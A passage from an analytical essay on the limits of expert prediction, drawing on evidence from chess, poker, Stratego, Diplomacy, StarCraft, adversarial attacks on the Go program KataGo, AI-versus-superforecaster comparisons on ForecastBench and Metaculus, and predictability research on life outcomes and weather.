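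| | Predictability (R) | Weighting (G) | Consistency (C) | Accuracy | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field near its ceiling | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Field far below its ceiling | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

Human accuracy is 0.38 in both fields, so measuring it alone would not show that a machine would gain almost nothing in one and a great deal in the other.

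Stock picking looks like a field with no room for better performance. Larrick and Feiler note that some investors do very well for a while but can't sustain it. If public information could predict a share's rise, other investors would already have bought the share and pushed up its price. Goldberg's clinicians fit the other explanation. A formula that applied their own weightings to the same test scores did better than they did, because they had applied those weightings inconsistently.

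Competition can also make the returns to expertise look flat. Larrick and Feiler give the example of American football teams choosing college players. Players picked early tend to have better careers, so scouting works. Yet no team picks reliably better than the others, because they have all invested heavily in scouting and are about equally good at it. That doesn't show that they are close to the best scouting possible. The same doubt applies to the stock market, which is hard to beat partly because so many skilled people are trying.

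The most direct way to decide between the explanations is to give a different kind of predictor the same information as the experts. If it does better, then better predictions were possible in that field. Researchers make this comparison for world events in tournaments between AI systems and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), and for medicine in trials of AI diagnosis. If the new predictor does no better, that is weaker evidence that the experts had reached the limit, because it may share their weaknesses. The evidence is stronger if several unrelated methods level off at the same accuracy even with more data and computing power.

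Comparing outcomes across matched cases measures irreducible error more directly. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers with identical records, and 300 of them default. No predictor that sees only those records can do better than giving each borrower a 30% chance of default, and anyone who has to answer yes or no will be wrong at least 30% of the time. But this limit applies only to predictions made from those records. If the bank could also see how the borrowers spend their money, it might be able to tell many of the 300 apart from the rest.

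### Intelligence and chess skill

Chess meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions unusually well, so it is a good test of how much expert skill depends on general intelligence. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. It compared chess skill with four broad abilities, which were fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, processing speed, and knowledge such as vocabulary. The average correlation was 0.24, so cognitive ability explained about 6% of the differences in chess skill.

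| Ability | Who took part | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Young players | 0.32 |
| Fluid reasoning | Adults | 0.11 |
| Fluid reasoning | Players without a rating | 0.32 |
| Fluid reasoning | Players with a rating | 0.14 |
| Numerical ability | All | 0.35 |
| Visual and spatial ability | All | 0.13 |
| Full IQ test | All | 0.10 |

The result for IQ is the least reliable. It comes from only six correlations, and it would have been 0.24 without one group of elite young players, in which those with higher IQs played worse.

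In the studies of rated players, ratings had an average standard deviation of 148 points. Given the correlation of 0.14, a player whose fluid reasoning is one standard deviation above another's (15 points on an IQ scale) would be expected to have a rating about 21 points higher (0.14 × 148). Under the Elo formula, a player with that advantage has an expected score of 53% against the other.

The true effect is probably larger than 0.14, because the rated players were more alike in strength than chess players in general, which makes any correlation with strength look smaller. Burgoyne and colleagues compare the rated players' spread with the 200 points that Elo used as a standard deviation. The usual correction for that difference raises 0.14 only to about 0.19, but a comparison with everyone who plays chess would need a bigger correction. It is also unclear whether age or experience weakens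 the link, since all the adults had ratings and most of the young players didn't.

In Medical Xpress (2016), Burgoyne compares strong chess players to top basketball players, whose height has almost no correlation with points scored because nearly all of them are tall. In the five chess studies that reported IQ, the average was about 120, compared with 100 in the general population. Practice may also let chess players get around limits in their ability, but this isn't true in every field. According to MSUToday's *Study links intelligence and chess skill*, working memory still predicted how well highly practised pianists could sight-read music.

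### Chess skill outside chess

If chess trained a general ability, learning it should help people with other things. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments in which children received chess lessons. These children scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the others in school subjects and tests of thinking. But in most of the experiments, the comparison group did nothing special, so the gain could have come from the excitement of a new activity or from expecting to improve. In the only chess study that gave the comparison group another activity, the gain was 0.10. Music lessons produced a gain of 0.25 over children who did nothing special, but 0.03 over children who did another activity.

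A much larger British trial supports the same conclusion. The Institute of Education tested chess lessons on nearly 4,000 children (World Economic Forum, 2017). *Does Chess Improve Math Skills?* (Rajawat) reports that the trial found no evidence of gains in mathematics, reading or science. A small benefit remains possible, because the same article cites a Danish study in which younger pupils who swapped one mathematics lesson a week for chess gained 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations in mathematics.

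Little of chess players' skill carries over to other fields because what they learn is specific to chess. Masters know an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which let them see a good move without calculating every line. In a classic experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon, masters could glance at a position from a real game and recall it much better than novices could. They lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random, because their memory was better only for the kinds of positions that occur in real games.

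A person's chess rating therefore mostly shows how well that person has learned chess, so it is a mistake to read the gap between Stockfish and Carlsen as a gap in intelligence. At 21 rating points per standard deviation of fluid reasoning, a 1,000-point lead would put Stockfish about 48 standard deviations above Carlsen, but Stockfish can only play chess.

The weak correlation between intelligence and chess skill doesn't show that much greater intelligence would be of little use in chess or elsewhere. The people in these studies differed only modestly in ability, and all had human memories and a human lifetime to practise in. The lack of transfer between human skills also doesn't rule out a machine that learns many skills by one method. AlphaZero used the same learning procedure for chess and Go, although it had to train separately for each game.

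## Games with chance, hidden information and several players

Chess and Go are two-player games without chance or hidden information, whereas most decisions outside games involve both, as well as more than two people. Poker adds chance and private information, Stratego hides the identity of the enemy's pieces, Diplomacy has seven players who negotiate, and StarCraft players must choose quickly from a vast number of possible moves. Programs have beaten strong human players at all of these games, so the results show how much each feature weakens a skill advantage.

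### Luck in poker

In no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player combines two private cards with five shared ones and can bet any amount up to all their chips. Before each hand, one player must make a bet called the big blind. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

Libratus was the first program to beat top professionals at the two-player game. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four specialists over 20 days. Its developers, Brown and Sandholm (2017), report that it won by 147 mbb a hand. A player with no edge would have had a 0.02% chance of doing so well. Strong professionals usually win about 50 mbb a hand (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, 2026).

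These figures reveal how much luck a hand involves. A chance of 0.02% corresponds to a result 3.54 standard errors above zero, so the standard error was 147 / 3.54, or about 41.5 mbb. Multiplying this by √120,000 gives the spread of a single hand, which is about 14,400 mbb. That is 98 times Libratus's edge. The formula for accumulating small edges then gives the number of hands after which the better player has a 95% chance of being ahead:

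n = (1.645 × 14,400 / 147)² ≈ 26,000

where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95%. The table compares Libratus's edge with that of a strong professional, assuming the same spread for both.

| Hands played | Chance of being ahead, edge of 147 mbb | Chance of being ahead, edge of 50 mbb |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 64% |
| 26,000 | 95% | 71% |
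| 120,000 | 99.98% | 89% |
| 224,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

In the Libratus match, each professional played about 1,500 hands a day. At that pace, one professional would need 17 days to play 26,000 hands and about five months to play 224,000. An earlier program, Claudico, lost to four professionals by over 90 mbb a hand, but according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), 80,000 hands were not enough to make that result statistically conclusive.

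Researchers can get an answer sooner by removing some of the luck from the results. A method called AIVAT estimates how much of each result came from the cards and the players' random choices, and subtracts it for the analysis, leaving the players' actual winnings unchanged. Provost and colleagues report that this cuts the spread of the results to a third, so a test needs only about a tenth as many hands.

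Brown and Sandholm used AIVAT to test Pluribus, a later program for six-player poker. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that Pluribus won 48 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 25, over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. In another test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, and Pluribus won by 32 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 15. Computing its basic strategy would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

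The strongest poker program as of March 2026 was GTO Wizard AI. Provost and colleagues report that over 150,000 hands it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition, by 194 (±41) thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. General-purpose language models were well behind it but improving fast. GPT-5.3, the best one tested, lost 160 mbb per hand, whereas GPT-4 had lost 1,362, more than twice what a player would lose by folding every hand. *PokerSkill* (2026) then gave GPT-5.5 written expert advice, without any poker training, and its loss fell to 57 (±21) mbb per hand. That is a smaller loss than Slumbot's, so by this measure a general model with good instructions plays better than a former champion program.

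### One contest and many

Backgammon has chance without hidden information, since both players see the dice and the board. Programs that learned by playing against themselves reached the top level there in the 1990s, but a weaker player with good dice can still win a game. The rating formula of the First Internet Backgammon Server therefore includes the length of the match:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D√N/2000))

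where D is the rating lead and N is the number of points needed to win the match. A player with a 200-point lead has a 56% chance of winning a one-point match, 63% over five points and 76% over 25. At 25 points the formula becomes identical to Elo's for a single game of chess.

Repetition helps only a player who survives the early losses. The two-player poker matches guaranteed this by giving both sides a fresh stack of 200 big blinds before every hand. Suppose instead that a player with Libratus's edge brings a fixed reserve and faces an opponent who never runs out of money. The chance that the better player eventually goes broke is roughly

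e^(−2 × edge × reserve / spread²)

The chance of losing the whole reserve is 24% with 1,000 big blinds and 6% with 2,000. These estimates are rough because they treat winnings as changing in many small steps, while a poker player can lose a whole stack in one hand. Even so, a player with a large advantage in skill still needs reserves. A company that stakes all its capital on one product may go bankrupt before it has made enough bets for its skill to show.

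Programs can sometimes repeat a contest much faster than people can. Pluribus takes about 20 seconds a hand when it plays against copies of itself, so 26,000 hands would take one copy six days and a hundred copies about an hour and a half. A trading firm could use this speed to make many small, separate bets. But a decision that comes up only once, such as whether to accept a merger, can't be repeated this way.

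### Hidden armies in Stratego

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em.

Hidden information makes it harder to say what a good move is. In chess, a strong move is strong however often a player chooses it, but in poker the value of a bet depends on how often the player makes it with other cards. Opponents soon learn to fold against someone who bets heavily only with excellent cards, so good players must mix their actions unpredictably. Most poker programs aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. In a fair two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium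 strategy can't lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, with each option equally likely.

Machines took much longer to play Stratego well than chess or poker. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which played at the level of human experts. It ranked third on the online platform Gravon, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The best human players were still ahead, even after an industrial effort involving dozens of researchers and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

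In 2025, the Stratego program Ataraxos played a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, and beat him with 15 wins, four draws and one loss (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train. Niemeijer had time to prepare because the games were spread over three weeks. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win. At that year's world championship, visitors played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

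Ataraxos's 85% score against Niemeijer corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. With only twenty games, the true lead could be anywhere from roughly 170 to 600 points, but even 600 is well below Stockfish's lead over the best chess players. Ataraxos may be less far ahead in skill, but strong play in Stratego also requires so much randomness that, as Sokota and colleagues point out, competent players beat top players more often than in chess. Presumably even a perfect Stratego player would lose some games.

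The low-cost success of Ataraxos at Stratego suggests that earlier programs needed better methods, and that it was always possible to play better than the best humans. Before 2025, a sceptic could have cited the game as evidence that more computing does little when most of the information is hidden.

Ataraxos uses one network to guess the hidden pieces and another to play out possible moves under several of those guesses. This works because its developers could simulate the game exactly and at millions of updates a second. Sokota and colleagues expect the approach to help with other strategic decisions for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Such a simulator is easier to build for a war game than for a real war.

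### Several players and alliances

An equilibrium strategy loses its guarantee once there are more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Spacing everyone evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to do it. If three players each compute a different equilibrium, they may end up next to each other even though nobody miscalculated.

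Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without this guarantee, so its absence need not matter in practice. But the experiment did not test alliances, because the players could not make deals and each hand usually comes down to two or three people.

Diplomacy is a much better test of the returns to intelligence in open domains. Seven players each control a great power in Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and no rule makes them keep their promises. Two weaker players can join forces against a leader, as rivals outside games sometimes do.

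In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which combines a language model for negotiation with a planner that predicts the other players' moves. It entered an online Diplomacy league anonymously and played 40 games against 82 people. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its share was about 1.8 times the 14.3% that an equal split among seven players would give. A strong player gains less from its advantage when six others can respond to it, though no comparison with a single chess game is exact.

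Much of Cicero's advantage seems to have come from tactics. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed the human players but had trouble with deception and persuasion. It apparently planned well enough to win against these players without being the best negotiator.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that programs play some variants of Diplomacy at superhuman levels. Language models have also begun to compete in Werewolf, a game about forming alliances and finding hidden traitors. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) uses it as a benchmark alongside poker. Ranking models against each other does not show how they would do in a group of experienced people, so there is still less evidence on talk and alliances than on chance.

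### Speed and unusual tactics in StarCraft

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight without taking turns. At any moment a player has around 10^26 possible actions and sees only part of the map. In January 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar won all ten games of its first matches against two professionals. It then lost an exhibition game to one of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. He repeatedly flew a small force to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and each time AlphaStar turned its main army back to defend. AlphaStar played that game under a new restriction on how it viewed the map, which may have contributed to the loss.

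A later version of AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II, above 99.8% of ranked players. According to the forum post *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, it also beat Serral, then the top human player, in a best-of-five match, but people could still beat it reliably with tactics designed against AI. Brown and Sandholm report that in both StarCraft and Dota 2, a team battle game, top players lost to programs at first but learned to beat them as they gained experience. They suggest that this may be because the training methods in those two games did not guarantee an equilibrium.

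A program could play well on average despite the enormous number of possible actions. But because so many actions were possible, its training included few or no examples of many unusual situations, and people could create those situations on purpose.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Go provides the best-measured example of this problem. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing copies of themselves, but this one played fixed versions of KataGo, starting with weak early ones and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

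The first attacker beat a version of KataGo that played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computers. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the protected version and produced an attacker with a more serious attack. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

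KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it examines 4,096 positions a move, but this attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. The Elo formula would convert the 97% result into a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, yet the attacker loses to amateurs, so a single rating can badly mispredict results against other opponents.

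People can copy the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, enough for a professional to beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

The attacker needed a copy of KataGo's network to train against, but not access to its internal settings. Access to a similar program may sometimes be enough. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The human expert did much better with the same idea, and also beat Leela Zero.

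KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The new version learned to beat the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers.

| Defence | Positions the defender examines per move | Share of games the new attacker wins |
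|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of neural network (vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

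More search helped the defender in several cases. The attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo won only 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*. But no defence worked against every new attacker, and some attackers needed 5% to 8% as much computing as the program they beat.

KataGo's original network builds up its evaluation of the board from small areas, so it might misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested whether this design was responsible by using a different type of network. The new network had the same weakness, so they suspect that training by self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter a strategy that no sensible player would try.

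Most of the successful attacks still involved rings. One exception made KataGo give away two stones for no reason and then run into the rule against repeating a position. KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that two attacks that looked new were still ring attacks. An amateur who learns about the danger once can recognise it in different shapes, whereas the programs learned to handle the particular rings they trained on but were often fooled by slightly different ones.

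Some of the results favor defenders. Training against a known attack took little computing, and in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

A player's average strength is how well it does against the opponents it normally meets, and its worst-case strength is how well it does against the most effective counter-strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every game to one who has noticed the habit. Playing at random breaks even on average against any opponent, so it is no better than always playing rock against the first opponent but much better in the worst case.

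A poker program's results against other programs can differ greatly from its results against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. Slumbot and another program, Act1, were within 20 mbb a hand of each other in direct play, according to *DeepStack* (2017). When researchers tested how much an opponent looking for weaknesses could win, Slumbot did 1,300 mbb a hand worse than Act1. A player who folds every hand loses only 750 mbb a hand.

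Ordinary tests miss such weaknesses. The forum post on superhuman performance points out that the 5% of games a program fails to win matter a lot if an opponent can steer towards them, even when a person wins only 90%. The post classes chess as a game in which people lose to the best engines even when they look for weaknesses, so the fortress positions that Stockfish misjudges differ in practice from KataGo's rings, which a person can set up in most games.

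Brown and Sandholm designed Libratus with this problem in mind. Each night, it computed better replies to the bet sizes its professional opponents had used most, so their search for weaknesses helped it fix them. The professionals also received a daily record of every hand Libratus had held, according to *AI Finds A Way*, but they still lost. Libratus often bet far more than was already in the pot, which people rarely do, and the professionals found no good response in 20 days.

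Playing many times reduces the effect of luck, which favours the stronger side, but it also gives the weaker side time to find a weakness and use it again. Libratus kept its advantage over 120,000 hands because it had few large weaknesses and repaired some of them. KataGo did not learn between games, so an expert who had found a way to beat it could do so repeatedly. In a contest that happens only once, the weaker side may get lucky, but it can't practise beforehand unless it has a copy of its opponent or something similar.

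| Feature | Effect on a single contest | Effect over many contests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Can make the result close to a coin toss | The better player almost always ends up ahead if it can survive early losses | Libratus's edge gives a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 hands and 95% after 26,000 |
| Hidden information | Makes upsets more common, because good play requires randomness | The stronger player still wins clearly | Ataraxos scored 85% over 20 games against the best Stratego player |
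| Several players who negotiate | The strongest player may still be unlikely to win, because others share the points and can unite | A clear advantage on average, with less evidence against top players | Cicero took 25.8% of the points in 40 games, against an equal share of 14.3% |
| Speed and many possible actions | Favours a program in ordinary play | People may find tactics that the program handles badly | AlphaStar beat top professionals, but others learned to beat it |
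| An opponent who can search for weaknesses | A much weaker player can win if it has prepared | The weaker player keeps winning until the program changes | An attacker that loses to amateurs beat KataGo in 97% of games, and a human expert copied it |

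## Forecasting world events as a test of headroom

In most of these games, programs went on to pass the best human players, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasting to turn out differently. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that chance plays a large part in such events, so trained people already forecast them about as well as anyone could. Tetlock's study of political experts left open how much better forecasts could get. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction can be tested, because forecasts about an election or war can eventually be checked against what happened.

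### Irreducible error and the Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if she wins and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if she loses. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

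Suppose an analyst knows only that governments win 70% of the elections they fight. The analyst's best policy is to say 70% every time, which gives an average score of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

An overconfident analyst with the same information, who says 90% every time, averages 0.25. In general, if an event has probability p given the available information and the forecaster says f, then

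average Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the forecaster's own error. Better judgment can reduce only the second.

New information changes the first term, as in the earlier example of a bank predicting defaults. Suppose opinion polls let the analyst divide the elections into two equal groups, one in which the government has a 90% chance and one in which it has a 50% chance. The average score falls to (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute irreducible error to randomness in the events themselves, which no information could remove. A Brier score doesn't distinguish this randomness from missing information, so a forecaster stuck at 0.21 may have reached the limit or may just not have seen the polls.

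Narayanan and Kapoor also say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration (a mismatch between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen). In the example, overconfidence worsens the score by 0.04. That is more than twice the margin by which superforecasters have beaten market prices, so whether one forecaster "meaningfully" outperforms another could depend on whether better calibration counts.

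### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from data series such as share prices and interest rates, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

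The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. The institute tested whether each system's gap to the superforecasters could be due to chance. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large between equally accurate forecasters, was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above 0.05, the level below which researchers usually call a difference real.

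Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgment about unusual events. On the data questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. Because the margins of error overlap so much, the institute concluded that the results are more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI leading them.

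This was earlier than forecasters had expected. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many of the superforecasters who gave early dates also thought the milestone would mean little, because so many of the questions reward access to data.

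The human forecasts in the comparison are old. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The superforecasters have never answered the questions on which the institute now scores AI systems. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of each question so that it can compare the two groups, and it acknowledges that the adjustment gets less reliable with time.

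Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In randomised trials, teams of forecasters beat individuals. The company also doubts whether the market questions need much judgment. One was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but its point about teams matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams.

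The published scores need care as well. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. ForecastBench calculates it as

score = 100 × (1 − √(C + a))

where C is the average Brier score of market prices over the whole pool of questions and a is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the same questions. The superforecasters' a stayed at −0.0173. C rose by 37% as harder questions entered the pool, and this lowered everyone's score. Cassi's 76.6 in August was therefore a lead of one point over the superforecasters on that day's scale, and well below the score that they had held in April.

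The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. On 19 November, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and he was still citing the July result.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a series called FutureEval, in which people and AI bots answer the same new questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes a season in which ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined their answers into a team forecast. This design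 avoids two of Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench, because the human forecasts are recent and the forecasters can work together.

The score for each question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table translates the scores into probabilities.

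| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the true outcome if professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The teams could still differ in skill, because the p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The professionals' true lead could be as much as 6.5 points, or the bots could be 6 points ahead. On the table's scale, the bots' true score could be anywhere from about 56% to 64%.

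In its July reply, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as showing that professionals led every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That described the four contests up to mid-2025, but both results since have been close to a tie.

The best individual forecasters are still people. In a summer ranking of individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Adding more bots to the team made its forecasts worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08 against the professionals. Averaging forecasts helps when their errors cancel out, but weak bots that use the same few language models and news services probably make many of the same errors.

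People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions a season. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that bots held the lead and five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on 20 August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on the ranking.

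### Market prices as a stand-in for the ceiling

Comparing AI with people shows which is better, but not how close either is to the limit. Dominus tried a different comparison. Each market question on ForecastBench comes with a price, or the crowd's probability on sites without trading, from about ten days before the forecast is due. Both the AI systems and the superforecasters could see this number, so a forecaster with nothing to add could submit it unchanged.

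By 11 August 2026, 527 entries had answered enough market questions for Dominus to test them. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Two would have passed if Dominus had tested them alone, but among 527 entries with no real advantage, a few will look better than the market by luck.

| Entry | Brier score minus the market's | 95% range | p-value |
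|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Dominus argues that these two can fairly be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it came top on largely the same data. The two entries differ by less than 0.005, much less than the uncertainty in either.

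ForecastBench scores entries against the price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news than the price the entries were shown. Dominus is therefore not quite right to describe the 442 entries as scoring worse than the price they were shown. Across 3,175 questions, the later price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the earlier one 0.0843, so some of the 442 may have matched the price they saw. Dominus also compared the published scores with the earlier price, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard were still no better than it.

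Language models that ForecastBench runs without extra tools depend heavily on being shown the market price. They scored 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. When shown the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by submitting it unchanged, so their adjustments made the forecasts worse on average.

A prediction market's price is a useful stand-in for the upper limit on forecast accuracy because it combines what many people know, and traders correct the errors they notice. If hundreds of forecasters with different methods fail to beat the price, it may already reflect most of the available information.

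But the superforecasters' result suggests that prices leave some room for improvement, and there is other evidence that they do. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, but they had systematic biases in some highly consequential areas, which a better forecaster could correct. Even an unbiased price may be far less accurate than the best possible forecast. For example, the analyst who says 70% before every election matches the rate at which governments win, but gets a Brier score of 0.21 when using polls could lower it to 0.17.

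Traders have also found prices that were wrong. In Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a company founder describes an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken the easiest profits and others were now running similar programs. As more AI systems trade, prices will reflect more of their forecasts. An AI that only matches the price may then be matching other AIs, which makes the price a worse test of how well AI can forecast.

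Interest-rate decisions show how hard it is to tell whether someone has beaten a market. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on US Federal Reserve decisions going back to November 2024 and found that the system, which relied heavily on market data, did about as well as the market. In September 2025, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market probability was in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. If the market was at 92%, their advantage in Brier score was only 0.0064. If there had been no cut, their score would have been worse than the market's by about 0.15. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the expected Brier score only if such forecasts are right more than 96% of the time, so a single success is very weak evidence that superforecasters can beat the market.

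### Measured limits for lives and weather

Irreducible error is hard to measure for world events because history happens only once. The Fragile Families Challenge came closer to measuring it for individual lives. It gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of facts about each child's first nine years. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had faced eviction (Salganik et al., 2020, *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*).

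The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. An ordinary regression using four facts about each family did almost as well. Since 160 teams with very different methods reached similar accuracy, cleverer analysis of these data would probably not have helped much. A larger sample might still allow better predictions, as might information that a survey may not record, such as whether a neighbour has started helping a child with homework.

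Weather forecasters have a better theory of their limit, which they have long put at about two weeks for day-to-day weather because small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) looked for the starting conditions that would make GraphCast, an AI weather model, predict the weather of 2020 most accurately. With these starting conditions, its errors at ten days fell by 86%, and its forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

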